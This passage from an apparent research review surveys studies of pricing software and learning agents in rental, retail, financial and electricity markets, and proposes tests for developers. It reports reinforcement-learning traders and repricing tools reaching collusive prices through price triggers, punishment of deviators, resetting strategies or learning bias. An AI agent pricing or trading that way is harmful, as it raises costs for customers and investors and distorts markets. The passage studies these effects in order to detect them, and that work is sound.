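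Higher rents and empty apartments don't by themselves show withholding, because a landlord who rents an apartment today gives up the chance of a better tenant next month, much as discharging a battery now gives up a later sale. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, in an article for PYMNTS, call this the option value of spare capacity. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore needed a conduct test, as Eschenbaum did. They estimated how tenants respond to rents and tested which model of landlord behaviour fit the data best. The best fit was joint profit maximisation among users of the same software, with an average markup increase of $25 a month per apartment. Across 4.2 million apartments, that would be about $1.3 billion a year.

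Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue that limited capacity can explain why the effect on each apartment is so small. When most buildings are nearly full, few tenants can move to a rival when their landlord raises the rent, so the rival gains little and landlords have less to gain by coordinating. The argument explains the size of the effect but doesn't show that landlords acted independently.

Shared information is a more serious alternative explanation. RealPage pools data from its clients, and landlords who know more may choose different rents even if each one maximises only its own profit. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two effects in a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*. They use *Bayes correlated equilibrium*, which covers all the outcomes that independent firms could reach under any pattern of shared information. Rents outside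 that range would be hard to explain without collusion. A similar method might help with the batteries, where shared forecasts raise the same difficulty.

Calder-Wang and Kim report that RealPage bought its main rival's software in 2017 and now has more than 80 percent of the market. This will make future tests harder, because fewer landlords use another provider and can serve as a comparison group.

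### Online repricing

Many online sellers use tools that adjust their prices automatically in response to competitors. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* compares prices before and after sellers start using one. The sellers cut their own prices by 16.93 percent, and prices in the market fell by 9.67 percent.

Providers of these tools then developed *resetting* strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow. Suppose two sellers have undercut each other down to $10, and one resets to $20 overnight. If the other's tool is set to stay one cent below its rival, it moves to $19.99, so both start the next day near $20. The study finds that resetting does raise competitors' prices. The two tools in this example don't have to learn anything or share a provider.

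These results are a reason not to judge software by its first few months. An early study of repricing could have concluded that it was good for customers.

| Market | Comparison | Main finding | What researchers can attribute to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian batteries | Actual bids with recleared alternatives | Weight near 1 on same-provider rivals' profits | Restraint linked to a shared provider, if the stored-energy values and ownership data are right |
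| German fuel | Stations, by who adopted locally | Margins up about 15%, or almost 40% where all adopted | Weaker competition after adoption, but not the role of a shared provider |
| US rentals | Models of landlord behaviour | Markups up $25 a month | Joint pricing by users of the same software, if the demand model is right and shared information is not the cause |
| Online repricing | Prices before and after adoption | Adopters' prices down 17%, market prices down 10% | Lower prices at first, and later increases from resetting |

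The fuel study has the clearest contrast between markets, but the rental and battery studies come closer to identifying the mechanism because they have at least rough data on who shares software. None of the four studies establishes that an algorithm learned to coordinate by itself.

### A test for providers

A provider can run a more direct test than any outside researcher. It can replay a past evening with the same forecasts and the same expected output from every battery, but mark its other clients' batteries as belonging to another provider. Software that serves each owner separately should submit the same bids. If the software offers more energy after the change, it had been holding energy back to protect the other clients' profits.

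This test would miss coordination built into shared default settings, because those settings stay the same whatever the labels are. To check for it, the provider can retune one battery's settings for that battery's profit alone, holding the others' bids fixed, and see whether the battery sells more in the evening peak.

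## Testing trading agents in financial markets

Traders on an exchange see prices and volumes but usually not who placed an order, and other people's orders move the price too. An agent can therefore punish a rival for breaking a collusive pattern only if it can tell the rival's trades from noise.

### Two informed traders and a market maker

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, extend Kyle's model of informed trading. Each period brings a new asset that pays its true value, v, at the end of the period, much like an option on its last day. The market has four kinds of participant:

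- *Informed traders* know v exactly. There are two in the main experiments, both Q-learning agents that choose how much to buy or sell.
- *Noise traders* buy or sell a random amount with standard deviation σ_u.
- *Information-insensitive investors*, such as pension funds hedging a risk, do not try to work out v. They buy when the price, p, is below the asset's average value, v̄, and sell when it is above. Their demand is −ξ(p − v̄).
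- The *market maker* sees y, the total of the informed and noise orders, and sets the price.

The market maker chooses p to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,(y - \xi(p-\bar v))^2 + \theta\,(p-v)^2 \,\middle|\, y\,\right]$$

The first term is the cost of holding whatever the investors do not absorb, and the second is the cost of mispricing the asset, with θ set at 0.1. When ξ is large, the market maker can pass almost every order on to the investors by moving the price by 1/ξ per unit. Price efficiency is then low, because the price follows the balance of orders instead of the market maker's best estimate of v.

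With ξ at 500, each unit bought raises the price by 0.002. Suppose v is 1 above its average and noise is negligible.

| Case | Each trader buys | Price rises by | Profit per trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price takers | 250 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Competitive benchmark | 167 | 0.67 | 55.6 |
| Collusion index of 0.75, based on profit | 146 | 0.58 | 60.7 |
| Cartel | 125 | 0.50 | 62.5 |

The traders face much the same temptation to deviate as the two batteries in the earlier example.

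### Price triggers in a quiet market

In theory, informed traders can sustain collusion with a *price trigger*. They trade cautiously until the price moves further than cautious trading would explain, then trade at the competitive level for a while. This works only if traders can infer from the price how much the others traded.

In the experiments, each agent sees the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. There are 3,100 possible states and 15 order sizes, so each agent has to estimate 46,500 values, one for each combination of state and order size. Training stops when every agent's strategy has stayed the same for a million periods.

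In a market with ξ at 500 and σ_u at 0.1, the agents reached an average index of about 0.75 and earned profits about 10 percent above the competitive benchmark. The gain in profit is smaller than the index suggests, because even a perfect cartel would earn only 12.5 percent more than competing traders.

To find out what kept profits high, the researchers added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against the agents. An order worth 0.25 percent of an agent's usual trade had no effect on average. Orders worth 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent all led the agents to trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts. A price trigger should produce such a threshold. When the researchers removed the previous price from the agents' information, the index fell to zero.

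The second result is stronger evidence than the response to shocks, since it shows that high profits in this market depended on memory of the price. Every shock in the main experiments pushed the price too far, so those experiments don't show whether the agents would react the same way to a price that moved too little. The researchers also compared the agents with a theoretical price trigger whose settings they had chosen to match the agents' profits and largest response, so the threshold is better evidence than the close match in the size of the responses.

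### A learning bias in a noisy market

With σ_u at 100, the agents no longer reacted when the researchers forced one of them to trade more, but profits stayed above the benchmark. Dou and colleagues attribute this to a learning bias that makes the agents discard aggressive strategies after unlucky losses. They call this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the price trigger "artificial intelligence".

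The example shows why the bias is hard to correct. If both traders buy 146 units, one of them could earn about 2 more by buying 177. But a typical noise order now moves the price by 0.2, which changes the profit on 177 units by about 35. With the learning rate of 0.01 used in the experiments, noise alone leaves a typical error of about 2.5 in the estimated profit, which is more than the trader would gain by switching.

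After several lucky trades, the agent overrates a strategy, but it keeps using the strategy and soon corrects the estimate. After several unlucky trades, it stops using the strategy, so the estimate stays too low. Profits vary more on large orders, so the agent is more likely to abandon them. When both agents make this mistake, they end up trading cautiously and earning more.

A learning rate of 0.001 would reduce the typical error in the example to about 0.8, but learning would take roughly ten times as long. In Dou and colleagues' March 2025 draft, collusive profits in noisy markets rose with the learning rate, which fits this account.

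### What happens when noise rises

The two mechanisms predict opposite effects of noise, which gives developers a way to tell them apart.

| Change or test | Price trigger | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| More noise | Collusive profit falls | Collusive profit rises |
| More weight on future profit | Collusive profit rises | Little effect |
| More informed traders | Collusive profit falls, from four traders upwards | Collusive profit falls |
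| One agent forced to trade more | Both trade more in the next period | The other does not react |

As noise increases, collusive profit falls when the noise begins to hide the rival's trades, then rises when the learning bias becomes the main source of that profit. A developer should therefore test several noise levels, because comparing only one low and one high level could miss the dip.

Price triggers dominated when σ_u was below about 3, and learning bias dominated when it was above about 20. The two colluding agents together typically trade about 270 units, so noise amounting to 7 percent of informed trading was enough to make price triggers rare. In Kyle's original model, noise orders are typically as large as the informed trader's, so learning bias is probably the more relevant risk in a busy market. Price triggers are more plausible in a contract that only a few large firms trade.

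Dou and colleagues also prove that price triggers cannot work when pricing is efficient. Informed traders must then trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, so it is hard to tell from the price whether one of them has deviated. Their experiment on this point, with ξ at 5, is less convincing than the proof. With θ at 0.1, the market maker's estimate of v still has a weight of only 0.4 percent in the price. The main difference from the earlier market is that each noise order moves the price a hundred times as far, so the result may be another effect of noise.

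### Effects on prices and other investors

Under both mechanisms, more collusion made prices less informative, increased mispricing and reduced liquidity. In the table above, at an index of 0.75, the price reflects 58 percent of the news about v instead of 67 percent. Dou and colleagues' measure of informativeness, the variance of informed orders divided by the variance of noise orders, would be about 23 percent lower.

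Their measure of liquidity is harder to interpret. It depends on how much the market maker's position changes when noise traders buy one more unit. In the quiet market, the formula gives a drop in liquidity of about 30 percent under collusion, but the position changes by less than a millionth of a unit with or without collusion. Noise traders would face practically the same price impact in both cases.

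In that market, each agent earned about 54 per period, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. Competing traders would still have earned about 98 together, so most of this loss came from trading against better-informed traders. With σ_u at 100, the agents earned the same, while the investors lost 88 and noise traders lost 20. The noise traders would have lost about 20 under competition too, because their loss comes from their own effect on the price.

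### Is cautious trading collusion?

Brown (2025), in the Bloomberg column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. They define collusion by behaviour instead. Traders collude if they earn more than in the competitive benchmark and each could make a short-term gain, at the others' expense, by deviating. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that antitrust enforcers currently look for communication or shared intent, which leaves such conduct largely unaddressed. Dou told Fortune (2025) that financial regulators aim to protect competition and market efficiency as well as stability, which gives them a reason to care about the outcome even without intent.

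Brown has a good point about the word "collusion", especially for the learning bias, which Dou and colleagues concede might not count as collusion in the terminology of Calvano and colleagues. But ordinary caution about moving the price cannot explain the extra profit, because the benchmark already includes that caution. In the example, two competing traders buy 167 units each instead of 250 because each accounts for its own price impact. The finding concerns the further drop to about 146 units each.

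Another objection is that the agents are simple and, in the main experiments, identical. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025), a study of deep-learning traders that change the patterns they exploit, notes that most reinforcement learning research in economics and finance uses tabular Q-learning. Dou and colleagues reply that many more advanced methods build on Q-learning and that giving their agents more information strengthened the price-trigger route. They also tested agents with different learning rates, agents that learned their own learning rates, and a market maker that used Q-learning.

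The March 2025 draft says that identical algorithms help both kinds of collusion but are not necessary for either. It suggests that firms might use similar algorithms because they build on the same foundation models, or because they avoid upgrades that would start a race and wipe out everyone's profits. The first reason is plausible, but the second is weak because a firm that upgrades secretly gains before its rivals respond, just as a firm gains by undercutting a cartel. The draft also says that better algorithms could disrupt collusion based on learning bias.

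Training time is another problem. The experiments took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to converge, which is about three to 8,500 years at one trade a second during a 6.5-hour trading day. Firms would have to train their agents in a simulator first, as the researchers say hedge funds often do. A developer should therefore repeat the earlier rematching test with realistic noise.

Real markets also contain people who can adapt to the software. In *The Limits of AI Trading*, Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) compare AI traders with humans who reason strategically. They deliberately remove the AI traders' market power, so their design can't show whether human rivals would break up collusion.

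### When two agents sell the same share

In an *optimal-execution game*, several traders must each complete a large order by a deadline, and each one's trades worsen the price for the others. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) studies two agents that must each sell 100 shares in ten periods, starting at a price of 10. Prices follow the Almgren–Chriss model. Each share that either agent sells lowers that period's price by 0.002 and later prices by 0.001.

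Together, the agents would do best if each sold ten shares per period. But each has a reason to sell early, before the other pushes the price down. A low cost to both sellers here therefore corresponds to a high price in the earlier experiments.

The researchers compared agents with different information:

- Agents that chose their whole schedule in advance settled near the competitive benchmark.
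- Agents that saw the current price, their remaining shares and the time also stayed close to it. A network designed to give the price more influence did not change this consistently.
- Agents that also saw the earlier prices and their own earlier trades often reached lower costs for both sellers. Their costs settled between the benchmark and those of even selling, and extending training from 10,000 to 60,000 episodes did not close the gap.

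Different patterns of selling can produce the same price, so an agent can learn more about its rival from the history than from the latest price. This comparison is good evidence that memory changes behaviour. It is less certain whether the agents without memory were competitive, because that depends on the benchmark. The study's benchmark applies a formula for continuous trading to ten separate periods, while the follow-up below uses an equilibrium in which each agent can react at every step. The costs below follow from the numbers that both studies use.

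| Selling plan for both agents | First trade | Cost to each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Even selling | 10.0 shares | 13.0 |
| Benchmark in the memory study | 18.9 shares | 13.7 |
| Equilibrium with a reaction at every step | 27.3 shares | 14.9 |

Agents with costs near 13.7 look competitive by the first study's standard but clearly supra-competitive by the second's. The reward printed in the memory study also includes a charge for large trades, which would encourage agents to sell more evenly without any cooperation.

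### Do the selling agents punish deviations?

The follow-up, *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026), tests directly for punishment. Koulouris and Campajola trained ten pairs of agents with PPO, a method that lets them choose any trade size, and gave them access to the history within each episode. In every pair, both agents ended up with costs below the competitive benchmark.

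The researchers first trained a new agent against a fixed copy of the learned selling schedule and found a profitable deviation. They then forced one of the original agents to make the first trade of that deviation and let both agents continue as usual. The other agent sold more in periods two to five, which lowered the price while the deviator still had shares to sell. In all ten pairs, the deviator lost more from this response than it had gained by deviating. The punishing agent's cost hardly changed on average.

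The tested deviation was therefore unprofitable. The evidence that the agents learned the response in order to deter deviations is weaker. The agents adjusted orders of 100 shares by hundredths of a share, and they could respond to such small differences because the researchers had set price noise almost to zero. An unexpected sale of one share lowers later prices by only 0.001, which ordinary price movements would usually hide. As in the Q-learning market, more noise might end the punishment.

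The response could also be a habit of selling faster whenever the price falls. Forcing an agent to sell too little would help test this. The researchers point out that the responding agent had similar plans available that would have earned it more and hurt its rival less. They take its failure to choose them as evidence of punishment, but it could equally mean that training had not corrected its behaviour in a situation it seldom met. Deviations became rarer late in training, which fits deterrence, but the researchers were also reducing random exploration for most of that time.

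The punishment outweighed the gain in all 10,000 test cases. But because there was almost no noise and the agents were no longer learning, the 500 episodes for each pair and role were nearly identical, so the effective sample size is closer to ten.

### Market makers that learn

*The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) studies a learning market maker, who controls how strongly trades move the price, and a learning trader, who chooses how much to buy or sell. Price impact follows a square-root law. Each agent tries to increase the mark-to-market value of its cash and holdings.

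Neither agent can hold a negative amount of the asset, so a higher price makes both look richer. The market maker can raise the price over time by letting purchases move it further than sales do. If purchases and sales are equally likely, the average change per trade in the logarithm of the price, relative to its fundamental value, is

$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-s)$$

where b is the proportional rise after a purchase and s the proportional fall after a sale. If b is 2 percent and s is 1 percent, μ is about 0.0049. After 100 trades, the price would typically be about 63 percent above its fundamental value.

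Foscari and colleagues prove that agents reach such an overpricing strategy in finite time under a standard learning method, in which each agent repeatedly adjusts its strategy towards higher expected wealth. The agents don't need to communicate, and the result also holds when they care about long-run wealth.

The proof depends on the reward and on an asset that never pays out a known value. Much of the gain is the paper profit described in the section on distortion, since the agents could not sell all their holdings at the inflated price. In Dou and colleagues' model, by contrast, the asset pays v at the end of every period, so overpricing cannot build up. A developer can test a learning market maker by ending each episode with no holdings, the remedy described earlier, and by adding traders who sell when the price is too high. If the overpricing disappears, the reward was probably the cause.

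### Do learning traders amplify price swings?

Collusion can reduce price volatility. In the Q-learning market with ξ at 500, colluding agents react less to news, while noise moves the price about as much as it does without collusion, so prices move less overall but are also less accurate. The price trigger has the opposite effect because an unusual price move leads to a burst of aggressive trading. In the selling game, the final price is the same whether or not the agents cooperate, because both must sell everything, but cooperation makes the price fall more evenly. The market-maker model is the only one of these simulations in which learning pushes the price ever further from its fundamental value. Dou and colleagues leave bubbles and crashes to future work.

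Crashes are more likely to come from many traders reacting in the same way. Suppose a price falls by 1 percent, and each of n funds responds to every 1 percent fall by selling enough to lower the price by another 0.3 percent. The total fall, in percent, is

$$\frac{1}{1-0.3n}$$

as long as 0.3n is below 1. With one fund, the fall is 1.4 percent. With three it is 10 percent, and with four it continues until something else stops it. The funds do not have to learn or collude, and a test of one fund would give little warning.

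Older algorithms have already produced this kind of feedback. According to the report on the 2010 Flash Crash by the US regulators CFTC and SEC, a large trader used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program followed a fixed rule, aiming for 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume regardless of price. High-frequency traders passed contracts quickly among themselves, which raised the volume and led the program to sell faster. The volume it responded to therefore depended partly on how others reacted to its own sales. A five-second trading pause helped to stop the fall in prices.

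The losses of quantitative share funds in August 2007 are a closer example of correlated models. Khandani and Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, argue that one or more funds probably had to sell large portfolios quickly, which moved prices against funds with similar holdings and led them to sell too. Their explanation relies partly on simulated strategies because the funds' trades were private. Both events show that similar or poorly designed rules can be enough to cause serious disruption, though neither is evidence about reinforcement learning.

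Regulators' recent assessments mostly describe what could happen. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models or data could take correlated positions and amplify shocks. It also warned that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make stress more likely. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked good data. The AFM's April 2026 study was only exploratory. These assessments give good reasons to collect data on shared models, but they don't establish that learning traders have caused a crash.

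A developer can adapt the earlier fleet test to look for this feedback before deployment. In a simulator with realistic price impact, the developer triggers a sudden price fall and records how much further the price drops as more agents join, both copies of the original and different agents that use the same data or forecasts. The key measurement is how quickly the extra fall grows with each added agent, because in the example above the third fund adds far more to the fall than the first two combined.

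## Checking whether price-responsive schedulers destabilise electricity markets

Schedulers respond to a low price by charging, which raises demand and pushes the price back up. As in the earlier household simulation, the effect becomes large when a whole fleet charges in the same hours. The fleet's charging may then spread out over the night, swing from hour to hour or overload the local grid, depending largely on when the price responds.

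| When the price responds | Example | Effect of a large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Batteries bid, and one auction sets the price and the charging together | Charging spreads over several hours until their prices are equal |
| Later | The next price depends on the last interval's demand | Prices may settle, or swing ever wider |
| Not at all | A tariff fixes a cheap period months ahead | Every battery charges at full power when the period starts |

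### A price that responds one interval late

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, study a delayed response. In their model, the grid operator knows what electricity costs to produce but not how customers react to prices. Before each interval, the operator assumes demand will match the last interval's and sets the price at the marginal cost of supplying that amount. Customers see the price and decide how much to use, which determines the next price.

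A market with straight-line supply and demand shows when this settles down. Suppose that at a price p, producers supply cp megawatts and customers use A − bp. The operator chooses the next price so that supply matches the last interval's demand:

$$c\,p_{t+1} = A - b\,p_t$$

The price that reproduces itself is p* = A/(b + c). Measured from there, the equation becomes

$$p_{t+1} - p^* = -\frac{b}{c}\,(p_t - p^*)$$

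Each market interval multiplies the price's distance from p* by b/c and reverses its direction. Prices therefore settle if customers respond less strongly than producers (b < c), and their swings grow if customers respond more strongly. The ratio b/c corresponds to εβ/γ in the retraining theorem, and a market interval corresponds to a round of retraining.

Suppose producers supply 10 megawatts more for each euro the price rises, and the market balances at €50 and 500 megawatts. A disturbance then pushes the price to €60.

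| Customers' response | b/c | Successive prices |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MW per €1 | 0.5 | €60, €45, €52.50, €48.75 |
| 12 MW per €1 | 1.2 | €60, €38, €64.40, €32.72 |

For curved supply and demand, Roozbehani and colleagues compare *elasticities*, the percentage change in quantity for a 1 percent change in price. Prices settle if demand is less elastic than supply, by a clear margin, at every price. They can also settle when this condition isn't met. In one example, the ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity reaches 2, yet the paper proves the market is stable using a modified definition of elasticity. A ratio above 1 is therefore a reason to simulate the market, but it doesn't prove that the market is unstable.

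A stable market can still be volatile. Roozbehani and colleagues derive an upper limit on volatility that grows as 1/(1 − θ), where θ is the largest elasticity ratio. The limit is five times as high at θ = 0.9 as at θ = 0.5. In the straight-line market, volatility increases fivefold only if demand shocks arrive with the worst possible timing. With random shocks, the typical change from one price to the next is about 2.2 times as large at θ = 0.9 as at θ = 0.5.

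Customers who don't see the changing price make the market more stable. In a simulated day with prices set every five minutes, where only about 7.5 percent of demand didn't respond to the price, volatility was 51 times as high as without real-time pricing. In another simulation, about 70 percent of demand didn't respond and volatility was 2.3 times as high. The two simulations also used different cost curves, but the same pattern appeared in further simulations that varied the unresponsive share and kept the cost curve fixed. We may therefore learn nothing from a pilot with a few thousand customers about what happens when most customers join.

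The result depends on the forecast as well as the delay. In the straight-line market, an operator that averaged the last two intervals' demand would keep prices stable up to a ratio of 2. Prices are harder to stabilise in curved markets, where Roozbehani and colleagues tried forecasts based on weighted sums of past demand. These forecasts damped small disturbances up to a ratio of about 3, but could not make prices settle from every starting point once the ratio exceeded about 1.05. Announcing the price after the interval doesn't help if customers guess it from the previous price. Prices then follow the same path, but customers bear the cost of wrong guesses instead of the company setting the price.

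The model leaves out transmission congestion and limits on generators. For batteries, its biggest simplification is that demand depends only on the current price. A real battery stops charging when it is full, however low the price, so the swings can't grow forever. A battery also moves demand between hours, which can cause a different kind of swing.

### Home batteries with fixed and responsive prices

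Local grid operators worry about *rebound peaks*, new peaks in demand that appear when many devices charge in the same cheap hour. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) reviewed 18 simulation studies of home batteries and local grids. Almost all found such a peak, and none allowed the batteries to affect the price.

Hirth then simulated 100 German households on one local transformer, hour by hour for 2025. Half have solar panels, and up to half also have a battery that stores 8 kilowatt-hours and charges at up to 4 kilowatts. Each household minimises its electricity bill, knowing all prices for the month ahead. The study measures the import peak as the average demand on the transformer in the highest 1 percent of hours.

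When half of the households own a battery, the import peak is 83 percent higher than without batteries if prices are exogenous, but 6 percent lower if they are endogenous. At low adoption, the two versions give the same result because the fleet is too small to move prices. The peak is then lower than without batteries, since the batteries charge when local demand is low and discharge when it is high. With exogenous prices, the new peak appears once 15 to 20 percent of households have a battery.

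On the worst nights with exogenous prices, all 50 batteries charge at full power in the cheapest hour, drawing 200 kilowatts in total. Other demand at that time is 78 kilowatts, so the transformer carries 278 kilowatts, compared with a previous maximum of 169.

With endogenous prices, charging raises the price of the cheapest hour until neighbouring hours are equally attractive, so the fleet spreads out. It fills the night-time dip in national *net load*, which is demand minus wind and solar output, until net load is level. Hirth (2026), in *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks*, calculates how deep the filling is. If net load falls and then rises by r gigawatts per hour, and the fleet takes in E gigawatt-hours, the charging forms a triangle with height D and base 2D/r. Its area is the energy charged, so

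$$\frac{D^2}{r} = E, \qquad D = \sqrt{rE}$$

On the night of 9 December, r was 3.9 and the simulated national fleet could store 76 gigawatt-hours, so D is about 17 gigawatts. Divided among 190,000 identical local grids, that is 91 kilowatts per grid, less than half of what each grid's batteries could draw. Each grid also has 68 kilowatts of other demand, so its transformer carries 159 kilowatts, which is below the old maximum. The full simulation gives 163 kilowatts.

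The formula contains neither the price curve nor the batteries' maximum power. It doesn't need the curve because a level price requires level net load whatever the curve's shape. In the simulations, doubling the maximum power raised the exogenous increase from 83 to 214 percent, while the endogenous change stayed close to −6 percent. The calculation assumes that home batteries crowd large-scale storage out of the cheapest hours, which follows from the costs Hirth chose. If all storage shared the dip, the formula would give a total of 136 kilowatts, well below the simulated 163.

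Responsive prices also make the batteries behave less alike. As the price gap narrows, buying from the grid to sell back later becomes less profitable. Batteries then mostly serve their own households, whose solar output and demand differ. The average correlation between two batteries' hourly schedules falls from 0.88 to 0.54, and the number of hours in which the whole fleet charges or discharges at full power together falls from 169 a year to 7.

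### How far the result holds

Hirth calibrated the price curve by regressing German day-ahead prices on net load, comparing hours within the same day. The price rises with the cube of net load, and a fixed hourly term accounts for everything the curve does not explain. Without home batteries, the simulated price averages €91 per megawatt-hour, with an average daily spread of €119. The actual figures are €89 and €124. A single store of 60 gigawatt-hours represents pumped hydro, large batteries and foreign trade.

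The table gives the change in the import peak for a selection of the study's variations.

| Variation | Exogenous prices | Endogenous prices |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | +83% | −6% |
| Price curve half or twice as steep | +84% to +89% | −3% to −7% |
| Data for 2023 or 2024 | +76% to +79% | −3% to −1% |
| Batteries plan one day ahead | +87% | −1% |
| Single highest hour of the year | +65% | +3% |
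| Batteries twice as large and powerful | +224% | +12% |
| Batteries in all households | +224% | +15% |
| Measured demand from Zurich households | +133% | +23% |
| Batteries in a quarter as many local grids | +83% | +24% |

The gap between the columns is large in every row, but the reduction is less certain. With measured demand, the 6 percent reduction became a 23 percent increase, and with demand data from another Swiss city it became a 6 percent increase. Hirth argues that most transformers can absorb increases of up to 25 percent. A grid company would still want to use its own customers' data before relying on that.

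Electric cars are a harder test because they store more energy and charge faster. In *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026), half of the households have a car with a 60-kilowatt-hour battery that charges at 11 kilowatts and can also supply the home or grid. Adjusted for the 18 percent extra electricity that the cars use, the import peak rises by 260 percent with exogenous prices and by 5 percent with endogenous ones. Without that adjustment, the peak with endogenous prices rises by about a quarter, and a transformer has to carry the unadjusted load.

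Only four of the 38 earlier vehicle simulations in Hirth's review include the effect of charging on prices. In one, by Lilienkamp and colleagues, Germany's peak charging demand was 75 percent higher without this effect than with it. Even with it, charging reached 40 gigawatts in some hours. In another, Verzijlbergh and colleagues found no new peak on a Dutch cable when the country had little wind power, but a 47 percent increase when it had a lot. Price feedback seems to shrink rebound peaks reliably, though it doesn't always remove them.

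### An equilibrium and the path towards it

Roozbehani and colleagues found that responsive customers can destabilise prices, while Hirth found that responsive batteries level them out. The results are compatible because Hirth calculates an equilibrium, whereas Roozbehani and colleagues track how prices change over time. In the straight-line market, €50 balances supply and demand whether customers respond by 5 or by 12 megawatts per euro. A program that solves for the equilibrium therefore returns €50 in both cases, even though prices would move away from it in the 12-megawatt case.

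Hirth finds the equilibrium by solving one optimisation problem for the whole country each month, so the simulation doesn't model participants making forecasting errors from day to day. None of the variations in the table changes this. The simulation assumes that electricity retailers correctly anticipate how their customers' batteries will respond and account for this in their day-ahead auction bids.

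Retailers have a reason to anticipate how schedulers respond to prices. A retailer that ignores the response buys too little for the cheap hours and has to cover the shortfall in later markets, where prices are less predictable. If retailers don't learn, trading firms can profit by spotting the pattern and buying ahead. But in the vehicle study, Hirth notes anecdotal evidence that today's retailers do not anticipate the response. This may be because today's fleets are small, since the cost of ignoring them grows with their size. Until retailers adapt, the equilibrium result is a forecast of where the market could end up, and the exogenous result may be closer to what happens on a local grid.

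A retailer's forecasting software has to learn how customers' charging depends on the price. If it learns only how much they charged at each hour yesterday, it makes the same mistake as the operator in Roozbehani and colleagues' model.

### Posted prices and identical batteries

Under most real-time tariffs, households pay a *posted price*, which the retailer announces in advance and cannot change if demand differs from what it expected. Suppose 100 identical batteries each need to charge at 1 megawatt for one hour, at either 2 or 3 a.m. The wholesale price in each hour is €40 plus €0.20 for every megawatt charging. In equilibrium, 50 batteries charge in each hour and both prices are €50.

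Suppose the retailer posts prices based on the previous night, when 51 batteries charged at 2 a.m. and 49 at 3 a.m. The posted prices are €50.20 for 2 a.m. and €49.80 for 3 a.m., so all 100 batteries choose 3 a.m. The wholesale price at 3 a.m. rises to €60, and the price at 2 a.m. falls to €40. The next night all the batteries choose 2 a.m., and they keep switching for as long as the retailer sets prices this way.

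Even perfect forecasting doesn't fully solve the problem. When prices are equal, the batteries have no reason to split evenly, so no posted price can make them do so. Hirth points out that an equilibrium then exists only in a weak sense, and that the batteries would again respond in a definite way if they differed from one another or if their wear costs rose with use.

Those differences have to be large for the switching to stop, so slightly different settings on otherwise identical software would not be enough. Suppose owners' preferences between the two hours are spread evenly, from s euros per megawatt-hour in favour of 2 a.m. to s euros in favour of 3 a.m. If the retailer still copies last night's prices, the imbalance reverses each night and changes in size by a factor of 20/s. The swings die out only if s is above €20, which is the price difference the whole fleet causes by charging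 together.

Hirth tested households choosing at random among equally cheap schedules. Across 1,000 simulated local grids, the import peak was still 4 percent below the level without batteries. However, Hirth set the probabilities so that the expected national total matched the equilibrium. The test therefore shows that random differences between households do little harm, but not that battery use across the whole fleet would not concentrate in one hour.

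### Local clusters and fixed tariffs

The wholesale price responds to the national fleet, while a transformer carries only its own neighbourhood's demand. In Hirth's example, each battery draws about 1.8 kilowatts at the worst moment, and the transformer has 101 kilowatts to spare before it reaches the old maximum. A neighbourhood with 57 batteries, only 14 percent more than average, would use all of this if the rest of the country stayed at 50 per 100 households.

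Many transformers have more spare capacity than this because they must also carry the midday output of rooftop solar panels. In the example, solar exports reach 208 kilowatts without batteries, and a transformer built for that could serve nearly 80 batteries on the same night. Clouds are another risk because, if a neighbourhood is overcast while the rest of the country is sunny, low national prices can make its batteries charge at full power when its own panels produce little.

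Fixed time-of-use tariffs remove the protection altogether. A tariff that is cheap from 2 a.m. stays cheap however many batteries start charging then, so it is correct to calculate as if prices were exogenous, meaning unaffected by the batteries. Hirth reports that even a time-of-use tariff based on equilibrium prices produced the same peak as exogenous prices. A grid charge that varies by time of day can have the same effect if the grid company sets it in advance.

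Field evidence supports this. Lopez Garcia, Metcalfe and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 708 solar and battery installations at low-income households in Great Britain, on a tariff that was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. According to Hirth's review, average imports peaked at 2 a.m., about 40 percent higher than the evening peak had been before installation. *Warm Home Discount Industry Initiative Scheme* (Metcalfe and Schein, 2025) is a registration of what appears to be the same trial. It lists half-hourly electricity use as a primary outcome, so the researchers probably planned from the start to measure when demand occurred.

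The experiment is good evidence that rebound peaks occur outside simulations. It can't test whether responsive prices would prevent them, since the tariff was fixed and a few hundred batteries cannot move the British wholesale price. A Belgian study by Ovaere and Vergouwen comes closer to testing this, because it followed about 42,000 households, some of which switched to real-time prices. On circuits with ten homes and many real-time customers, the combined peak rose by only about 1 kilowatt, and on circuits with 25 homes the change was not significant. But these households also paid a fee based on their individual peak demand, which discouraged them from charging at full power, so the small effect doesn't answer the question either.

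### What to test before deployment

A developer should first run the schedulers with endogenous prices, because exogenous prices can greatly exaggerate the local peak. The developer should then replace the equilibrium calculation with a day-by-day simulation in which retailers forecast from past data, households see posted prices, and each day's charging affects the next forecast. If both produce the same pattern, the equilibrium is probably a reasonable guide. If charging in the simulation keeps switching between hours, the equilibrium result is not safe to use.

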